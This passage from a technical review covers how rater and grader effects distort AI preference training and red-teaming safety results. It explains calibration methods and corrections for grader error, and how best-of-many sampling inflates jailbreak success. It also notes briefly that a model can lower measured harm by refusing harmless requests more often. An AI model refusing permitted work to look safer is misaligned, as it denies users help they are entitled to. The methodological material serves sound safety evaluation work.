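The HelpSteer2 scores are harder to interpret because the public data don't identify the raters. Huang and colleagues treated each position in a response's list of ratings, from first to sixth, as a separate rater. They found systematic differences between the positions and take this as evidence that positions can stand in for raters. But the first three positions resembled each other and differed from the later ones. Every response has at least three ratings and only some have more, so the later positions cover a different set of responses. The differences may come from the responses rather than the raters.

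### Calibrating scores after training

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) corrects how a reward model's rewards translate into each rater's scores, without changing the training labels or the reward model. PEBS stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, a form of partial pooling.

1. Train one reward model on everybody's preferences.
2. For each rater, fit a straight line, score = a_j × reward + b_j, to some of that rater's scores. The offset b_j captures how generous the rater is, and the slope a_j captures how much of the scale the rater uses.
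3. Estimate how much slopes and offsets really vary between raters, by taking the variance of the fitted values and subtracting the part expected from noise.
4. Use these estimates to pull each rater's slope and offset towards the population's values.
5. Predict the rater's other scores from the adjusted line.

The main test used 1,394 people from PRISM, who scored chatbot responses from 0 to 100. Offsets had a variance of 116 across raters, and the noise in a single score had a variance of about 552. A rater whose scores average 20 points above the shared line therefore gets an adjusted offset of about 11 points with six scores, or 18 points with fifty.

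| Calibration | Typical error on held-out scores |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One line for everybody | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater, without pooling | 23.73 |
| PEBS | 23.33 |

PEBS reduced the error by 8.58% compared with the shared line (95% interval 7.59% to 9.42%). The reduction was 7.55% when the test used each rater's later scores, and 5.88% when it used whole conversations left out of the calibration. The error still rose for 28.1% of raters. Raj advises using the shared line until a rater has given at least five scores, because PEBS did worse than the shared line at about three scores.

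Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, so most of the benefit comes from knowing how generous each rater is. Some of that benefit would remain even if the rewards were shuffled at random. A rater's offset cancels when the same person compares two responses, so PEBS mostly improves predictions of scores and does little for a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons.

The model ordered 68.34% of preference pairs correctly both with and without PEBS. The share had to stay the same because a straight line with a positive slope never changes which of two responses scores higher. One rater had a slightly negative slope, but this didn't affect the result. Raj also reports that the average Bradley-Terry loss fell by 5.7%, although the loss on the typical pair hardly changed. Raj attributes the gain to a minority of raters with unusual offsets, which is odd because an offset can't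 affect the gap between two responses scored by the same person.

PEBS made predictions much worse with some base models. Raj tested it using HelpSteer2's five scoring criteria, such as coherence and verbosity, as stand-ins for raters. When the reward models had been trained on coherence scores, PEBS reduced the error in predicting coherence by 42% with Phi-3-medium but increased it by 171% with Llama-3-8B and by 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. The rewards from the two failing models varied little, which makes it hard to fit a line to them, though Raj doesn't claim that this caused the failures. On actual raters' scores from PRISM and PluriHarms, PEBS helped with all three reward models tested. A developer should still check it on held-out scores whenever the reward model changes.

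Raj also gives a formula that uses data from a small pilot to predict the gain. Its predictions were within 0.2 percentage points of the actual gain on four datasets, but on MultiPref it predicted a gain of 18% when the actual gain was 0.5%. MultiPref records preferences on a five-point scale, which doesn't fit the method's assumption that scores are normally distributed.

### Whether the trained model improves

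Predicting raters' scores more accurately doesn't necessarily produce a better chatbot. Raj provides only limited evidence on trained models. In one experiment, reinforcement learning with the uncorrected reward collapsed once the model had moved a certain distance from its starting point, while training with the PEBS reward did not. The short description of the experiment doesn't establish whether the difference came from calibrating the raters or from rescaling the reward.

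In another experiment, Raj relabelled preference pairs with the corrected reward and trained new models on them with DPO. Accuracy in predicting the choices of people outside the training data rose by 8.8 percentage points for a Llama model (one run) and 12.9 for a Mistral model (seven runs). However, if the same rater's line is applied to both responses in a pair, the corrected reward ranks them in the same order as the uncorrected one. The gain may therefore come from replacing people's labels with the reward model's predictions. Raj doesn't report relabelling with the uncorrected reward, which would test this.

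Huang and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they tested the answers of the models they trained. The table shows how often each model's answers beat a GPT-4 model's on AlpacaEval 2, an automatically graded benchmark, after a correction for length.

| Model, data and training method | Before preference training | Every rater counts equally | Reliability method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MultiPref, DPO | 30.3% | 35.6% | 38.3% |
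| Qwen2.5-7B, MultiPref, DPO | 49.1% | 50.8% | 52.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MultiPref, SimPO | 49.1% | 73.1% | 80.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, HelpSteer2, SimPO | 30.3% | 28.6% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HelpSteer2, DPO | 49.1% | 44.3% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HelpSteer2, SimPO | 49.1% | 31.0% | 38.5% |

Across all models, methods and measures, the reliability method did better in 32 of 36 comparisons and worse in four. Huang and colleagues mark 15 of the gains as statistically significant. Some of the largest gains only partly reversed damage that training had done to the model. Both Qwen models trained on HelpSteer2 in the table would have scored higher with no preference training.

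Most of the gain seems to come from the new labels and dropped ties rather than the weights. For the first model in the table, the weights alone gave 35.8%, the new labels alone 37.5%, and both together 38.3%. Removing pairs on which raters said they were unsure gave 36.1%, so the method does more than discard low-confidence choices. Huang and colleagues used only the helpfulness ratings and ran no safety test.

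Fang and colleagues also report that models trained with their method performed better on four preference datasets. The method represents disagreement about each response but has no term for individual raters, so its success wouldn't show that correcting rater effects helps.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report the experiment most relevant to safety in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate 1,761 responses to gender-related prompts, then trained seven models with DPO on differently processed versions of the toxicity ratings.

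| Treatment of disagreement | Change in measured toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Part of this difference may come from the amount of data, since each response had about three ratings and keeping them all gives roughly three times as many training labels as keeping one per response. Raters disagreed on about 85% of responses, so requiring unanimity discards most of the data. Averaging also leaves one label per response, yet it did nearly as well as keeping every rating. Averages preserve how toxic people found a response on the five-point scale, which may matter more than preserving who disagreed.

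None of these studies shows that estimating individual rater effects makes a trained model safer. A developer could test this by training two models on the same pairs, one with the rater correction and one without, and repeating each run several times. People who contributed no training labels should then grade both models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one. The test should include harmless requests too, because a model can lower its rate of harmful answers by refusing more often.

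### How weighting can silence a minority

Weighting raters by agreement, like filtering them by it, can penalize a difference of opinion as if it were carelessness. Suppose the reward gap is 2 points on every pair, and a rater with a β of 2 shares the majority's preference on 80% of the pairs and holds the opposite preference on the rest. She will pick the majority's preferred response on 79% of the pairs, and the rater-specific model will estimate her β as 0.66. Her choices will then count for less on every pair, including those where she agrees with the majority.

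Repeating some pairs without telling raters can distinguish her from a careless rater. She would make the same choice again 96% of the time, while a rater who shares the majority's values and really has a β of 0.66 would do so only 67% of the time. A developer who wants to weight raters by consistency should therefore estimate consistency from repeated pairs rather than from agreement with others.

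When raters of safety data are weighted by their agreement with the whole pool, the discounted opinions may concern real harms. *Whose View of Safety?* compared simulated small panels from one demographic group with panels of everyone else. Panels of South Asian, Latinx and Black raters flagged for bias 24 to 28 images that the other panels marked safe. Weighting by agreement would tend to discount those flags.

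Training can neglect minority preferences even when all raters are weighted equally, and giving minority raters lower weights would make this worse. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) tracked DPO on data with conflicting preferences. The reward gaps for majority preferences grew, while those for minority preferences started negative and kept falling, so the model moved further from what the minority had chosen.

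PEBS carries a milder form of the risk, because partial pooling will understate how members of a minority group differ if they each contribute fewer scores. Raj recommends checking minority raters separately when unusual opinions matter for the decision.

It is reasonable to give less weight to raters who misapply a written policy if their error rates are estimated from items with expert labels. When the ratings measure a population's views, agreement with the majority should not affect the weights. In both cases, the developer should compare each rater group's average weight on each topic before training. If raters from one community have low weights only on hate speech, someone should read the pairs on which they disagreed with the majority before training begins.

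## Correcting measured safety results

After training a model, developers attack it to test its safety, then publish the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that graders judge to have produced a harmful response. The rate is higher when attackers are more skilled or graders are quicker to call a response harmful, so two equally safe models can get different rates if different people attacked or graded them.

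### Attackers who grade their own attacks

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), an early Anthropic study, 324 crowd workers made 38,961 attacks on language models and rated their own success from 0 to 4. They considered about 35% of their attacks successful.

Three reviewers then rated each of 1,000 transcripts on the same scale. Fleiss' kappa for the attacker and the three reviewers was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers counted only a 3 or 4 as a success, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's ratings. So attackers probably judged somewhat differently from reviewers, though kappa doesn't show whether they gave higher or lower ratings. The reviewers could also discuss examples in a shared chat channel, which may have brought their standards closer together.

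Ganguli and colleagues also scored harmlessness with an automated grader. Models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew according to this score, but larger models were no harder to attack than smaller ones according to the attackers' own ratings. The grader was trained on crowd workers' choices of the more harmful of two responses, and the human-feedback models had been trained to score well on the same kind of grader. Part of the trend may therefore come from larger models being better at producing what the grader rewards.

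To check whether a few unusual attackers had produced the results, the researchers fitted a mixed model with an intercept for each attacker, and the main results held. But when the outcome is the attacker's own rating, this intercept combines the attacker's skill with how generously they rate. A worker whose attacks average 3 may be good at attacking or easily satisfied. About 50 of the 324 attackers also made some 80% of the attacks. For estimating how attackers in general would do, the 324 therefore provide no more information than about 77 people who each made the same number of attacks.

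Ganguli and colleagues doubted that crowd workers could grade every answer, because judging bomb-making or drug-making instructions takes knowledge of weapons or chemistry. Later evaluations divide the grading in various ways. In STAR, matched raters graded conversations that other people had produced. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to grade most responses, along with human reviewers.

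In Anthropic's 2026 chemistry trials of Claude Mythos 5.1, each of the three experts both worked with the model and graded it. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a 0. Having all three experts grade all three transcripts would help explain the difference. If the other two also gave the third expert's transcript a 0, the model probably helped less in that scenario. If they gave it a 3, the third expert is probably harder to impress or already knew more.

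### A model with attackers and graders

A developer can extend the earlier rater models to include the attacker:

log-odds that the grader counts an attempt as a success = vulnerability of the system + skill of the attacker + ease of the request + severity of the grader

The severity term has a plus sign because a severe grader judges more responses unsafe. As in the earlier models, the attackers, requests and graders are usually random effects.

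The model can separate attackers' skill from graders' severity only if several graders judge each attacker's transcripts. If only Ben grades Ana's attacks, the model can estimate only the sum of her skill and his severity. Attackers should also work on every system, and several of them should try the same requests. If graders disagree about which system is worse, the model should also include a system-by-grader term.

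The developer should report the success rate averaged over graders, which differs from the rate for a grader of average severity. Suppose the terms add up to −2 logits for an average grader, who would count 12% of attempts as successes. A grader one logit stricter would count 27%, and one a logit more lenient would count 5%. The three rates average 14.5%.

The interval around the rate also has to account for differences between graders. Suppose 16 attackers each make 50 attempts on one system, and eight graders each judge a random 100 of the transcripts. The graders count 6%, 8%, 9%, 10%, 12%, 13%, 16% and 22% as successes, an average of 12%. The standard deviation of these eight rates is 5.1 points, so the standard error is 5.1/√8 = 1.8 points. The last row below also assumes that attackers' true success rates have a standard deviation of 8 points.

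| What the interval allows for | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 800 independent grades | 1.1 | 9.7% to 14.3% |
| Differences between the eight graders | 1.8 | 7.7% to 16.3% |
| Differences between graders and between attackers | 2.7 | 6.4% to 17.6% |

The first interval is right only if the developer wants to know how these particular people would do on more attempts of the same kind. A published rate usually implies a broader claim, for which the last interval is appropriate.

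### What a Welch test assumes

Yuan and colleagues tested a form of safety training that rewards a model for being as helpful as it can within the policy, instead of teaching it either to comply or to refuse. For the automated grading, each model answered about 9,000 prompts four times. Welch's t-test is a common way to compare two such sets of ratings:

t = (average of A − average of B) / √(variance of A's ratings / number of A's ratings + variance of B's ratings / number of B's ratings)

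The test allows the two models' grades to have different variances, but it assumes that every grade is independent, and grades for four answers to the same prompt are not. If those grades have a correlation of 0.5, the 36,000 grades for each model carry only as much information about its average as 14,400 independent ones. The test also doesn't account for both models having answered the same prompts, which usually makes the estimate of the difference between them more precise. A developer can deal with both problems by averaging each model's four grades for each prompt, taking the difference between the models, and testing those 9,000 differences.

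The same problem arises when each human reviewer rates more than one response. In the earlier example with ten raters per system, a Welch test would give a standard error of about 0.05 for the difference between the systems. That is slightly too large if the same ten people rated both systems (the correct value is 0.045) and far too small if each system had its own team (0.228). If the systems share reviewers, the developer should calculate each reviewer's difference between the two systems and test those differences. If the teams are separate, the developer should compare the reviewers' averages.

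Yuan and colleagues average helpfulness only over the responses graded safe, so a grader's strictness about safety can also change the helpfulness result. If a strict grader marks the most detailed answers about viruses as unsafe, the helpfulness average excludes those answers.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

When a grader applies a written policy, a developer can correct the measured rate for the grader's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp). The measured rate p consists of the harmful responses that the grader caught and the safe ones that the grader flagged:

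p = true rate × Se + (1 − true rate) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

true rate = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose two graders judge the same responses, 10% of which are harmful.

| Grader | Se | Sp | Measured rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags readily | 0.90 | 0.95 | 13.5% | (0.135 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 10% |
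| Flags reluctantly | 0.70 | 0.99 | 7.9% | (0.079 − 0.01) / 0.69 = 10% |

If each grader had judged a different system, the second system would have seemed over 40% safer.

The correction can also give an impossible rate. If the first grader flagged only 3% of responses, the corrected rate would be −2.4%. The developer can report this as zero, but should first check whether the grader's specificity on these responses is 0.95, since false alarms alone should then have produced a flag rate of about 5%.

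In practice, the developer has to estimate the error rates from responses with known labels, which adds uncertainty. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive a large-sample formula that is equivalent to

squared standard error ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m_safe + θ² Se(1 − Se)/m_unsafe] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here θ is the true rate, n is the number of graded responses, and m_safe and m_unsafe are the numbers of known safe and known unsafe responses used to estimate the error rates. The table applies the formula to the first grader, with 5,000 graded responses, 200 known safe responses and 200 known unsafe responses.

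| True rate | Measured rate | 95% interval if the error rates were known exactly | 95% interval with estimated error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.5% | 8.9% to 11.1% | 6.6% to 13.4% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 0.2% to 1.8% | 0% to 4.6% |

Uncertainty in the error rates triples the width of the first interval and makes the second almost useless. When harm is rare, most flags are false alarms, so the corrected rate depends on the exact specificity. In the second row, the corrected rate would be 2.2% if the first grader's specificity were 0.96 instead of 0.95, and slightly below zero if it were 0.94. More known unsafe examples would barely help. The developer would need about 6,600 known safe responses, instead of 200, to reduce the standard error to half a percentage point.

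The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is called Youden's index, or J. A grader who flags at random has a J of 0, and the correction magnifies every error when J is small. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites an old warning from epidemiology that a corrected rate can be further from the truth, on average, than the raw one. This could happen with the second grader above, whose raw rate is 2.1 points too low. A correction based on only 20 known safe and 20 known unsafe responses would have a standard error of about 3.3 points.

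### Prediction-powered inference

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) distinguishes methods that model the grader's error rates, such as Rogan-Gladen, from methods that don't. Prediction-powered inference doesn't. It combines many automated grades with a few human ones:

corrected rate = grader's rate on the large set − (grader's rate − human rate on the small set)

Suppose an automated grader flags 13.5% of 5,000 responses as unsafe. People grade another 400 responses from the same system, chosen at random, and find 42 (10.5%) unsafe. The automated grader flags 58 of the same 400 (14.5%), which is 4 percentage points too high, so the corrected rate is 13.5 − 4 = 9.5%.

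A tuned version, called PPI++, starts from the human rate and gives the automated grades only as much weight as they deserve:

corrected rate = human rate + λ × (grader's rate on the large set − grader's rate on the small set)

The developer chooses λ to minimize the standard error. With the first grader above, λ is about 0.61, and the corrected rate is 10.5 + 0.61 × (13.5 − 14.5) = 9.9%. With a useless grader, λ would be zero and the corrected rate would equal the human rate.

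Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples the basic version is more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the grader is perfect, and that the tuned version is even more precise. The next table applies their variance formulas to the first grader, with 5,000 automated grades and 400 randomly chosen human grades.

| Method | Standard error if 10% are unsafe (points) | Standard error if 1% are unsafe (points) |
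|---|---|---|
| The 400 human grades alone | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.45 | 1.35 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Tuned version | 1.04 | 0.47 |

For the rare harm, Rogan-Gladen and the basic version are both much worse than using the human labels alone, and the tuned version is barely better. These figures are rough, because 400 random responses would contain only about four unsafe ones. The simulations by Chen and colleagues don't settle how the methods compare for harms this rare, because their lowest true rate was 10%.

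A developer measuring a rare harm can get a more precise estimate from the same number of human grades by sampling equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses, then weighting the grades to correct for oversampling the flagged ones. In this example, that would cut the standard error to about 0.27 points. However, the 200 unflagged responses would probably include no unsafe ones, and finding none would still be consistent with harm in up to 1.5% of all the responses the grader passed, so the published interval has to allow for that possibility.

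Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on real data, using people's choices between Claude Opus 4 and three other models on Chatbot Arena. They kept the human choices for a random 10% of each set, used GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 to judge the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times. The 90% intervals had an average width of 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan-Gladen, most of the range from 0 to 1. The average was 0.35 to 0.44 for the basic prediction-powered method and 0.27 to 0.30 for the tuned version. In some comparisons, the uncorrected intervals never contained the true rate.

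The tuned method clearly did best, but each set had only 41 to 49 human choices. From those choices alone, the usual formula would give an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. The automated grades seem to have added little. Both models were weak judges on this task, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46.

Prediction-powered inference also works when the ratings should measure a population's views, because it needs only the share of people who object, not a true class for each response. With either method, the corrected figure reflects the standards of the human graders. If two lenient reviewers graded all 400 responses, the corrected rate will be too low for most purposes, and its interval won't account for their leniency.

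### Error rates that differ between systems

A developer comparing ten systems can measure the grader's error rates once and use them in the Rogan-Gladen correction for all ten if those rates are the same for every system. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which they differ. Attacks on two systems succeed equally often, and the grader judges 80% of each system's responses correctly, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. The error rates below are calculated from those figures.

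| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Grader's sensitivity and specificity | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.90, 0.70 |
| Measured rate | 46% | 60% |
| Corrected with the average error rates | 38% | 62% |
| Corrected with each system's own error rates | 50% | 50% |

Correcting both systems' results with the average error rates widens the false gap from 14 points to 23, because the correction divides the gap by J, which is 0.6.

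Real systems can differ in ways that affect graders. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two kinds of automated grader often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for harm, but rarely made this mistake with other models. They also mention that measured success rates fall as responses get longer, possibly because length affects the grader.

Fiedler tested shared error rates on exam questions with known answers. Mistral Large graded the answers of two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. The table shows Gemma's estimated accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

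| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| No correction | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

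In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind. The grader had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. Prediction-powered inference gave the right direction but overestimated the difference, and its interval excluded the true value. In mathematics, the shared correction again made a false difference look larger. These tests measured correctness rather than safety, but the correction uses the same arithmetic for both.

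Fiedler recommends checking J for each system, and the difference in J between systems, before trusting a shared correction, but this check can miss a serious problem. In mathematics, the shared correction failed even though the interval for the difference in J included zero. In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, J is exactly 0.6 for both systems because the grader's higher sensitivity on B offsets its lower specificity. Fiedler treats a small difference in J as necessary but not sufficient, and also asks for sensitivity and specificity. A developer should compare the grader's sensitivity and specificity directly for each system.

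Even a direct comparison of the grader's specificity on the two systems is imprecise with few labels. If specificity is about 0.95 for both, the estimated difference has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points with 200 known safe responses from each system. The developer could easily miss one extra false alarm per 50 safe responses on one system. For a rare harm, that excess could be larger than the true difference between the systems. Separate human grades for each system cost more, but they are safer when the result will be published.

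Studies of automated safety graders support this caution. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated graders' judgments with human judgments on thousands of responses to attacks on four models. The graders' accuracy varied with the model attacked and the kind of attack, and was often close to chance. Sometimes the graders agreed almost unanimously on wrong answers. However, people checked only responses that another automated grader had flagged. This left out the many plain refusals, which are easy to grade, so accuracy on all responses would probably be higher.

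The selection also limits the study's correction, which multiplies the measured success rate by precision, the share of flags that are right. In the earlier example with a true rate of 10%, the first grader flags 13.5% of responses and two-thirds of those flags are right, so the corrected rate is 13.5% × 2/3 = 9%. This is one percentage point too low because it leaves out the harmful responses that the grader didn't flag, and nobody can estimate how many there are from flagged responses alone.

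In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) compared how two graders scored the same responses to the same attacks. One was Garak, a tool that runs automated attacks and grades the results mostly by matching words and patterns, and the other was a language model. The two graders disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories. Erez and colleagues estimate that the choice of grader can change reported rates by up to 33% in either direction. Most of their reference labels came from another language model, so the study is better evidence that graders differ than of which one is right.

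### When two attack success rates are comparable

Two success rates can be impossible to compare fairly even when every response is graded correctly. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine a published comparison in which one jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and another on 31%. For the first method, 392 responses were generated for each request and the most promising one was graded, while the second method was graded on a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time, so the first method could have scored higher just because it had more tries.

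To show the effect of repetition, the researchers sent plain harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a high temperature. At least one response was judged harmful for 83% of the requests. In another study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same model, also with about 50 tries but with a different grader. The 2022 Anthropic attackers also got more than one try, because they saw two responses at every turn and picked the more harmful one.

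Drawing more responses to a request also makes a false alarm more likely. If a grader has a specificity of 0.99 and makes independent errors, it will flag at least one of 50 safe responses 39% of the time, and at least one of 392 safe responses 98% of the time. This may explain why, in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that draws many responses had the highest raw success rate on one model but the lowest after correction. If a developer counts a request as broken when any response to it is flagged, the correction must use error rates for whole requests, not single responses.

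The requests used in a test can also make its safety rate misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from a published test. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one request, that seven were borderline, and that two were harmless. Even if a grader correctly records that a system answered such requests, the safety rate will be misleading, and correcting for grader error cannot fix it.

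### What to disclose about graders

Fiedler offers a reporting checklist for automated graders, and Chouldechova and colleagues make recommendations for red-teaming. Neither covers everything a reader needs to know about human attackers and graders. Taken together with the problems above, they suggest that a published safety rate should come with the following information:

- what counted as a success, under which policy or for which population, and how many tries each request allowed
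- how many people attacked and how many graded, what expertise they had, how unevenly they shared the work, and whether anyone graded their own attacks
- whether the same graders judged every system, and whether they knew which system they were judging
- the version and instructions of any automated grader
- the graders' sensitivity and specificity for each system and main type of attack, with intervals, the number of safe and unsafe responses behind them, and who decided the correct labels
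- the raw rate next to the corrected one, with the name of the correction and whether the systems shared any error rates
- which sources of uncertainty the interval includes, such as attackers, graders, requests, repeated runs and estimated error rates

Developers can publish nearly all of this without releasing dangerous transcripts. For the system with eight graders, the developer could report that the graders counted 12% of 800 attempts as successes, with a 95% interval of 6% to 18% that allows for differences between graders and between the 16 attackers. If the limit for release were 15%, the developer couldn't yet claim that the system had passed, and grading more attempts by the same people would do little to change that.
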